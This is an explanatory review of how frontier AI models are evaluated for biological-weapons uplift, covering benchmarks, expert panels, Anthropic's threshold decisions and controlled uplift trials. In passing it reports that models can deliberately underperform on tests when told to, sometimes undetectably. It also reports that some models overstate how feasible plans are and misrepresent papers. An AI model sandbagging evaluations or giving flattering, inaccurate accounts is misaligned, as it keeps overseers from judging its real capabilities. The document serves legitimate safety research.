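### Longer tasks

A model can answer individual questions well and still fail to finish a project. To test this, evaluators give it a goal, access to tools such as web search and programming software, and enough time to take many steps. They score the finished work against a list of requirements and compare the score with human experts' scores or a threshold set in advance.

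Anthropic uses two long virology tasks it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. The model has to plan a complex process from beginning to end, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the best scores among its more heavily safeguarded models were 0.89 and 0.91. Among the weaker models it released with lighter safeguards, the best were 0.76 and 0.64. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

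The February figures count the best of five attempts at each task. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on a single attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. Counting the best attempt is reasonable when the aim is to find the limit of what a model can do. But a user benefits only if they can tell which of the five answers is best, and a novice might not be able to.

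The UK AI Security Institute had models write detailed laboratory instructions for dual-use procedures. An automated grader built from AI models scored the instructions out of ten, and a score below five meant that at least one essential component was missing. The Institute then tried some of the instructions in a laboratory to check that the scores were accurate. In late 2024, models first produced instructions that the Institute considered feasible.

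Models did less well on a design task they had to complete from start to finish on a computer, though they were often from the same generation as models that had outscored people with PhDs on biology questions. They could find the information they needed online, even from general instructions, but struggled to turn it into a complete design.

The two results are compatible, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can allow a model that usually failed a task to usually complete it. The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so the finding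 may no longer describe the best models.

SecureBio's results from 2026 suggest that the gap has narrowed, although its tasks are different. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on tasks combining biology with programming, but still made simple mistakes such as submitting badly formatted code. In another test, SecureBio had models rebuild specialised AI tools for biology, each from a scientific paper describing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered an average of 82% of the originals' published performance.

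Completing a task on a computer does not guarantee that the result would work in the real world. Anthropic intends to drop one of SecureBio's automated design tests because it is increasingly concerned that good scores are weak evidence that the designs would be biologically viable.

### Questioning by specialists

Specialists can look for weaknesses that the written test questions miss. They talk to the model at length, challenge doubtful answers and follow up anything that worries them. They then judge how useful the model's help was, sometimes on a fixed scale. The method is slow and expensive, and the result depends heavily on who asks the questions.

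Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity spent three days testing Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, using both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions. They concluded that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of obtaining a known biological weapon, but that it still made critical errors that would prevent many people from succeeding. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved on its predecessors, but not by enough to increase the harm. Anthropic did not repeat the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, so the February 2026 Risk Report lists the Opus 4 finding for that model. Opus 4.6 scored higher on the automated tests, so the finding could understate what the newer model can do.

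Anthropic's outside specialists rated the help they received from Mythos 5.1 on a scale of 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant saving an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant help that only a world-leading expert could give. The median rating from the biology specialists was 2. Two chemistry specialists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and another gave it 0. No specialist has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4. The specialists also judged the attack scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible, but they had guided the work, so some of that feasibility presumably came from them.

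In the same exercise, the model behaved in ways that no test score would show. It tended to present optimistic plans and reassure users about practical obstacles, but it readily revised a plan when someone challenged it. It sometimes gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and a few of its errors were large. People who knew how to question its advice usually caught the mistakes, while others carried them forward. This suggests that two users of the same model could end up with plans of very different quality.

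SecureBio reached a similar view of OpenAI's models. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory work in virology and microbiology, spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. They found its scientific reasoning strong and nuanced, and concluded that its potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, SecureBio judged that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because the model's judgement was limited. These are a few people's opinions, formed without a comparison group, so "uplift" here refers to their estimate of how much the model helps rather than a difference measured in an experiment.

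### What a high score leaves open

Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, published a review in 2026 that is mostly about what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. In the formula for expected harm, a test score has some bearing on the chance of success. But to estimate that chance from the score, a risk assessor has to make assumptions about who is using the model, what else they need and how often a good answer leads to success.

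Scores become less useful as models approach the top of a test. This is called saturation, and it can happen well below 100%. Justen found that models had stopped improving on several older question sets while still well short of full marks, including the biology part of WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. Justen took this as a sign that some of the questions or their official answers were wrong. In June 2025 Ho and Berg considered the three public question sets that developers used most, and judged LAB-Bench and WMDP to be largely saturated, but not the VCT. Models still get around 40% of the VCT wrong, but they have outscored every expert who took it, so the human baseline no longer helps to interpret their scores.

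Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, looked for the questions that still carry information. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

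where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a one-point rise in ability from the level of the question takes the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73%. If the model is already four points above the question, the same rise takes it from 98% to 99%, a change that testers would struggle to detect. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are now uninformative in this way. But some still distinguish between models, and recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. So a flat average across a whole set of questions could conceal an important improvement on the few that matter.

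A high score may also reflect memorization, because public questions can end up in the text that developers use to train later models, which may then repeat answers from that text. Keeping questions private protects against this but makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a score means. Ho and Berg complained that most of the tests without public descriptions were so opaque that readers had to take the developers' word for the results. They accepted that some secrecy keeps hazardous details from spreading, but noted that developers also left out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores.

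McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, to address this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from that spring. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

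The format of the questions also matters, because a multiple-choice test only requires a model to recognise the right answer. Someone with a real problem has no list of options and may not know what to ask. Newer tests address part of this problem by requiring free answers. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists hold, and graders check each answer for points it must include and points it must leave out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Free answers are harder to mark reliably. The UK AI Security Institute uses AI models as graders and says that checking their reliability is still a significant part of its work.

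Ho and Berg noted that written tests generally miss the physical skill people acquire through practice and barely address access to a well-equipped laboratory. They thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of physical skill, since some tacit knowledge can be put into words and the VCT tests for it. Even so, they concluded that the evaluations available in 2025 did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, although the evaluations did make this plausible.

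### Ruling risk out

Developers use these tests mainly to identify models that are clearly not capable enough to worry about. A model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be much help with it. A model that answers well may be very useful to an attacker or hardly useful at all, so developers do not usually present a high score as proof of danger.

Invented numbers can illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would seriously help a novice. A model that would do so has a 95% chance of getting a high score, and one that would not has a 60% chance. By Bayes' rule, a low score reduces the evaluator's estimate from 20% to about 3%, while a high score raises it only to 28%. If models improve until all of them get high scores, whether or not they would help a novice, the evaluator learns nothing from a high score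 and the estimate stays at 20%.

Anthropic has gone through roughly this sequence. When it released the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it judged that it could rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, so it applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests. By February 2026, all the models in Anthropic's comparison had beaten the experts on the VCT, and the company said it reported the score only to measure the trend. Opus 4.6 had also scored above the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic used, whereas Sonnet 4 had been close to it on three and well below it on the fourth.

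A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. OpenAI expects GPT-5.5 Pro to beat one of its specialised biology models on some tests, partly because GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its results may understate what models can do. It has also found that some models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, and that this is sometimes hard to detect, though by December 2025 it had seen no evidence of models doing this spontaneously.

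Once a developer can no longer rule out the risk, it can either look for stronger evidence or assume that the model is dangerous and safeguard it. In February 2026 Anthropic was mostly assuming danger for known threats. It compared new models with Opus 4 on automated tests, applied the stronger safeguards to any that were similar or better, and kept its expensive trials with human participants for weaker models whose status was in doubt. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it left the company with less direct evidence about how much its most capable models would help a person than it had for some of its older ones.

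## Evidence on whether models can contribute something new

For known threats, a developer can assume that a model is dangerous and safeguard it. Doing the same for novel threats would block more useful research, because the questions someone would ask while designing a new weapon overlap with ordinary research at the frontier of biology. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed its classifier guards only at known weapons. It was unsure whether it could make the risk from novel ones very low without blocking so much useful research that society would be worse off. What a developer should do therefore depends heavily on whether models can contribute anything new.

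### New to whom?

Suppose a home baker asks a model how to keep bread fresh for longer. The model might suggest a technique that professional bakers use every day, which is new only to the user, or one that nobody has published, which is new to the literature. Either way, the baker can find out whether it works only by baking a loaf and waiting.

A model that offers nothing beyond the published literature can still help an attacker considerably, but mainly with known threats. A novel weapon would require a correct idea that is not already in the literature. People can easily mistake an idea that is new to them for one that is new to everyone. When experts tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in April 2026, several independently observed that it was most helpful in the areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because errors are hard to notice outside one's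 own field.

When a model proposes a novel threat, evaluators have no agreed answer to grade it against, and nobody can safely build it to see if it works. Evaluators therefore have to rely on the opinions of specialists, who are scarce and do not always agree. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.6, PhD-level participants used the model to write reports on novel biological work. Some of the reports worried some of Anthropic's experts, but no report worried all of them.

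In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a new kind of catastrophic biological threat before a technical report describing it was published. Esvelt graded their answers with a rubric. The ten who used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search, but a study this small could have detected only a large difference, and the model is now very old. The design is also hard to repeat because it requires a threat that people have already identified but not yet made public. Once the report was public, developers could train later models on it.

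### Panels, proxies and unpublished data

Anthropic relies most on its panels of specialists, who rate uplift on the 0-to-4 scale and feasibility from 0 to 3. A feasibility score of 0 means the plan has fundamental errors at several steps, and a 3 means a motivated expert could carry it out largely as written. Anthropic gives more weight to the uplift rating because experts can devise feasible scenarios without a model. In April it also said it would count it as a sign of danger from novel threats if at least a third of the panel, and no fewer than three people, gave the model a 4 for uplift.

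Testing models on harmless research problems avoids asking anyone to invent a weapon. Anthropic has paired biologists with people skilled at using language models and given each pair 16 hours to solve a difficult defensive problem in plant science. Some of the biologists were specialists in that field and others were generalists. Independent experts graded each pair's plan. If the generalists do as well as the specialists, the model has presumably supplied what the generalists lacked. The exercise therefore tests whether a model can replace a specialist rather than whether it can contribute something new, since a generalist could catch up by using knowledge that specialists published years ago.

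Evaluators can also check a model's answers against unpublished experimental results. Anthropic works with a biotechnology company that gives the model some of its measurements. The model must predict the rest and propose new candidates that would score well. Fifty-seven skilled people have attempted the same problem. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1's average score was higher than the scores of 75% of them for proposals and 90% for predictions. Memorisation cannot explain these results, so the model was working out something it had not read. But someone else had chosen the problem and decided what counted as a good answer, and those choices are much of the work in open-ended research. Anthropic calls success on this test necessary but not sufficient for designing something new.

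### The verdicts from February to November 2026

In February, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a set of questions about creative work with harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. But specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it did not consistently produce insights beyond the published literature. Anthropic considered the question set weak evidence and judged that the model could not yet give substantial help with a novel weapon to either a well-resourced group or a novice. It rated the risk as low "with substantial uncertainty" and acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

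In April, a panel of more than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median uplift rating of 2. Only two of the biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours to write a plan with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was likely to succeed and to which the model had contributed a lot. The experts on the panel, by contrast, consistently arrived at largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplied abilities people already had, and that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

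Anthropic conceded in April that many models had already passed its threshold of "significant help" if the wording was taken literally. By June it had reworded the threshold to cover models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. The company said the new wording better expressed what it had meant all along. Even so, a model could now speed up an expert team considerably and still be below the threshold.

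Anthropic found roughly the same with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, and that it might already replace world-class specialists in a few areas. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though higher than for any earlier model, and restricted access to the model's more advanced biology capabilities.

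The strongest evidence for crossing came from the plant science exercise. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce the same plans. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

With only six teams, however, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) if generalists and specialists were equally good. The result is therefore consistent with the gap having closed, but does not show that generalists had become better than specialists. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not measure how large the gap would have been without it.

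However, reviewers rarely saw an approach they considered truly novel. The model tended to overcomplicate designs, and it sometimes carried out a plan after detecting a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that its models were "positing novel hypotheses" in the life sciences. This claim and the reviewers' judgment can both be true, because a scientist who asks for many hypotheses and discards most of them may be satisfied with one good one, whereas a grader looking for a plan that holds together from start to finish will be harder to satisfy.

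SecureBio's view of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month was similar, since it found meaningful help for experts but limited judgement in the model itself.

In July Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be below the threshold for novel weapons but treated it as capable of helping with known ones. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, with less doubt. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no better, and some rated it lower. Both specialists and generalists reported that Mythos 5.1 gave them no ideas they didn't already have, and it tended to return to the same design however they phrased the request. It almost never invented citations any more, but it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found, an error that only someone who knows the field is likely to notice.

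Anthropic also repeated the plant science exercise, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, the reverse of the June result, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which group. The best generalist team received the highest score for innovation. The two rounds suggest that a generalist with a strong model can do nearly as well as a specialist on this kind of planning task, but they are too small to show which group does better.

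An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but found the evidence thin. The verdict depended, it noted, on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. It also estimated that the people who attempted the problem with unpublished data had between two and ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model, so the score might understate what the model could do. A second group of experts is about the only available check on a verdict that rests on judgement. The review's strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no such check for biological and chemical dangers, although it had given outside evaluators a version of the model to test for other dangers.

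Anthropic again decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, was below the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's safety documentation, quotes results from an exercise with two research problems, one in biology and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the graders were estimating the time needed to write plans they did not expect to work. Anthropic found that the model still overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

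### Whether the tests would catch a sudden step

Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about new AI models, agreed with the November verdict and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had made the difference, but worried about a later model. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the failings that now hold these models back, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed its decision.

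This doubt is reasonable because a panel measures what a model does with the prompts and software that exist at the time. Anthropic expected better prompting and software to reduce some of Mythos 5's weaknesses, such as invented citations, and a user could make those improvements after release. But in September it reported that the shortage of new ideas had persisted despite sustained efforts to overcome it, which is somewhat reassuring.

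Small panels are also likely to miss rare events. Suppose a model produces a new and workable idea in one session out of 200. If twelve experts hold one session each, there is a 94% chance (0.995¹²) that none of them sees such an idea. Someone who ran the model 1,000 times would get about five, but would have to recognise them among the other 995 or so. The model's inability to tell good ideas from bad ones may therefore protect against misuse more than its inability to produce good ones. If so, a general improvement in the model's judgement, not specific to biology, could suddenly increase the risk.

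*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) raises a related objection to how the decision is structured. When a developer has a single threshold at the far end of the scale, any missing ability can be used to argue that the model has not crossed it. The paper proposes adding earlier warning levels, with triggers that the developer commits to in advance. Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger precautions, and the developer would have to justify not taking them. The June decision on Mythos 5 shows why this might be useful. Anthropic added safeguards even though the model was below the threshold, but it did so at its own discretion.

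### Originality in ordinary research

Peaceful research, which scientists can discuss openly, gives indirect evidence of what models can contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for the leading AI developers, cites a model that in 2025 generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. The hypothesis pointed to a promising route to new treatments, but that is still some way short of a working treatment.

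Originality can be hard to establish even when research is public. Suppose a company reports that its AI agents, searching public databases, have found an enzyme that nobody has described. A university laboratory then replies that it had already found the same enzyme but had not yet published the result. The laboratory would have made the discovery first, even though the published literature did not include it.

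Two groups can find the same thing independently, so the overlap would not show that either copied the other. Outsiders would also need to know how closely people had guided the search before deciding how much of the finding to credit to the model. The scientists in this invented case could compare their records in public. An evaluator judging a proposed weapon would have less evidence, because the relevant unpublished work might be secret and nobody could run the experiment.

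The evidence that models can be original is much clearer in fields where people can check answers easily. Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.2, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Physicists can check such solutions line by line. The finding that models rarely produce novel ideas in biology therefore probably does not show that they are generally unable to be original. It may partly reflect how long it takes to test any idea in biology, whether it comes from a person or a model.

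### Specialised biological models

Specialised biological AI models process biological data roughly as language models process text. Researchers use them to analyse living things at the molecular level, predict the effects of changes, and design new biological material. The models can produce designs that no one has published. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI of this broad kind to design a synthetic virus, the first organism not seen in nature to come from the technology.

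Using such models normally takes training in both biology and computing. An agent based on a general language model might supply much of that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes two concerns about such agents. They could lower the barrier to entry by letting people with less expertise use existing abilities, which would not require the agent to advance biology. They could also raise the ceiling of harm by helping sophisticated groups develop something worse than they otherwise could.

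Panels found that language models had few new ideas, but an agent with the skill to operate a specialised model could obtain new designs from it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends evaluating the two together, because testing either one alone may not reveal the danger.

The brief describes its concerns as preliminary. They are based on conversations with experts and on early evaluations in which agents managed basic tasks with such tools. The brief does not estimate how likely misuse is. It also stresses that the tools differ greatly in risk and that many serve defensive or purely analytical purposes.

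### Help to experts or help to novices

Much of the public debate is about whether AI could enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon. Some writers on biosecurity think this is the wrong thing to measure first, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they will benefit from a model's new ability before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices succeed with a model's help, experts may have had that help for years. Past cases give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

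The April results for Mythos Preview are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. The experts produced feasible scenarios and the biologists without relevant experience did not, but experts can devise such scenarios unaided.

The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if given the means. A country of 300 million people would then contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with PhDs would include 0.2 on average. If a model raised a hostile expert's chance of success by ten percentage points, it would add 0.02 expected successes. Raising the 300 novices' chances by less than a hundredth of a percentage point each would add as many. Bettelheim and Owens report that more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology in 2026 also saw help to less-skilled people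 and states as the main threat.

The arithmetic assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause an epidemic, that people act alone, and that every success does equal harm. A state or a wealthy group can recruit experts, and an expert with a novel weapon might kill many more people than a novice with a known one. Dividing people into experts and novices is also too simple, since Righetti's calculation depended heavily on science graduates, who have some training but would not count as specialists.

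The two sides are partly answering different questions. The case for watching experts is mainly about timing, and it holds even if novices eventually account for most of the danger. Those who would watch novices point to the total number of possible attackers, but that is no reason to wait for novices to succeed before taking precautions. Tests with experts are therefore the better early warning, but they are harder to run as controlled experiments. Novices start from a similar level, so random assignment produces comparable groups fairly easily, whereas a virologist with 20 years of experience and one with three may differ by more than any effect of the model. Researchers could get around this by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and comparing the results.

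## Controlled trials with people

Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. Test scores and specialists' ratings cannot measure uplift because they don't make this comparison. In some trials, volunteers write plans or answer questions at a computer, while in others they do practical laboratory work with harmless materials. Two trials published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Models helped novices a great deal in the computer trial but had no clear effect in the laboratory trial.

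### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers assign volunteers to groups at random because people who chose to use the model might also be better at finding information, and their success would be wrongly attributed to the model. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but in a small trial chance may still put the three most capable people in the same group.

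The control group usually has access only to the internet. Ordinary search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to block these summaries or tell participants to avoid them. The control group therefore searches without AI, as many people no longer do.

Graders should not know which group a piece of work came from, because a grader who expects the model to help may give higher marks to the group that used it. Volunteers always know which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those without the model may try less hard as a result, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

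Researchers also decide in advance what will count as success, and ideally register the decision publicly. To test for an effect, they calculate a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when this is below 0.05. A team that measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a model that had no effect could expect one of them to be significant by chance. If it hadn't chosen its measure of success in advance, it could then present that one as the finding.

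### The planning trials of 2024

RAND ran one of the first such trials. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack on paper, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how viable the plans were. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the P value was 0.64 and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the trial could easily have produced this result even if the models helped somewhat.

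OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from January 2024. The participants were 50 people with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI also gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen half of each group. Participants had up to five hours for five written research tasks, and outside specialists marked the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used the model.

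With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so the results do not show that experts gain more than students. Some of the gain in completeness may also come from writing habits, because a model writes out every detail, while a person with a search engine may find the same detail and not record it.

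OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With 25 people in each group, *d* has to be about 0.8. If the standard deviation were two points, GPT-4 would have had to raise scores by 1.6 points, nearly twice the experts' gain.

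The two organisations described similar statistical results differently. RAND reported no measurable change, whereas OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" and suggested that its non-refusing model, larger sample and different tasks might explain the difference. Walsh (2024) fairly argued that both trials had limitations too serious for their results to be conclusive, and that they were more useful as guides to designing better trials. Developers replaced the tested models long ago, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

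### Comparing a result with a limit

In 2025, Anthropic ran a planning trial whose result it could compare against a limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The institute looked at seven developers that July and listed no such trial for the other six.

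The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 percentage points), and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13). Anthropic had decided that a model would need its stronger safeguards if people using it scored more than 2.8 times as high as the control group.

The average score with Opus 4 was 63%, about 2.5 times the control score of 25%, which is under the limit. But if the true average could be anywhere from 50% to 76%, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, a range that includes the limit. A developer can conclude that the model helped people write better plans, because even 50% is twice the control score, but cannot conclude whether the uplift was above or below the limit.

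Sonnet 4's range is 31% to 53%, or 1.2 to 2.1 times the control score, which is entirely below the limit. A developer could therefore reasonably clear Sonnet 4 based on this trial, but not Opus 4. Consistent with this, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards only to Opus 4. The general rule is to compare the limit with the top of the range, since a company that used the middle would have cleared both models.

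Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the control group's 25% as exact. Anthropic's report gives no error range for that figure, though a score from 8 to 10 people must have one. If the true control score were 22%, Opus 4's ratio would be 2.9, which is over the limit. Sonnet 4's ratio would reach 2.8 only if the control score were as low as 15%.

A limit set as a ratio can also become impossible to exceed if the control group scores high enough. If the control group had scored 36%, a perfect score of 100% would have been slightly less than 2.8 times as high, so no model could have exceeded the limit. If a company kept the same ratio, the test would become easier to pass as its volunteers got better at searching the internet.

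Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. The scores measure how close the graders thought the plans came to succeeding, so a score 2.5 times as high does not mean that an attack would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed. If all the plans would have failed, the chance of success was close to zero in both groups.

#### A stricter test for uplift

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested an unnamed model before its release. The biology part of the trial had 139 participants, all of whom had taken at least one relevant course but none of whom had finished a degree in the subject. One group of 45 made a plan using only the internet, then revised it with the model on a second day. Another 45 planned without the model, and 49 planned with it from the start. Experts graded every plan without knowing how its author had produced it.

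Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" as an improvement of at least 10% of the scale on some measure of the plans' quality that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. They found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases.

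This result is more convincing than RAND's for two reasons. The same method found material uplift for one of the three other kinds of weapon that the trial covered, so it could detect an effect. (Amazon then retrained that model, and it no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.) Comparing first and revised plans also made uplift easier to find, because people had a second day to improve their work and no control group revised its plans without the model.

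But the rule favors the model when results are uncertain. If the true improvement were exactly 10% of the scale, random variation would put the measured figure below 10% about half the time, however large the trial. Because the rule also requires two comparisons to pass, Amazon's method would miss an uplift at its limit at least half the time. If Anthropic's 2.8 limit applies to the top of the uncertainty range, uncertainty counts against the model, so a small trial leads to more caution, whereas under Amazon's rule it leads to less. Two companies could therefore report opposite conclusions from identical data, and readers need to know which rule a company used to interpret a statement that a trial "found no uplift".

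### Novices answering questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on questions with known answers instead of plans. They worked on eight sets of tasks, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with model access could use several models at once and check one against another. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added halfway through the study.

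Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so at 5% accuracy the odds of a correct answer are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 18%. The novices were about three and a half times as accurate with models, which is still a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, or roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times the accuracy.

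On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, and the higher score beat that of expert virologists. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets that had expert scores. The experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, did not take part in the trial, so the comparison between novices and experts was not randomized.

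On most question sets, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them. The best model got 60.5% on LAB-Bench by itself, against 42.2% for people using models. The novices evidently discarded some correct answers or failed to ask for them. Although 83% tried to verify answers, a person who knows little biology has few ways to tell which of two confidently worded answers is right. The exception was a very hard set of general short-answer questions, on which people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

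One long task showed no benefit from models. Novices with the internet scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the main advantage of a model, which was finding the right information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is correct, the size of the uplift depends a good deal on how hard the information is to find by other means.

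Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, switching between working with and without models from task to task in a fixed pattern. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in ability, but ten people are a weak basis for conclusions about novices in general, and the narrow-looking interval does not reflect this weakness. The researchers assigned the other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to work either with or without models on the longer tasks.

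Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90% of participants using models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards as they stood in mid-2025.

### In the laboratory

Laboratory trials are slower and rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted the same three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

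Three people in the model group finished, compared with one in the control group, but this difference could easily be luck. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, three or more of them would be in the model group by chance 26% of the time. The researchers described their results as consistent with uplift and called for larger studies. They allowed everyone a second attempt and reported that, in total, four people in the model group and three in the control group had finished. The control figure does not match their own account, which describes only one more success in that group, for a total of two.

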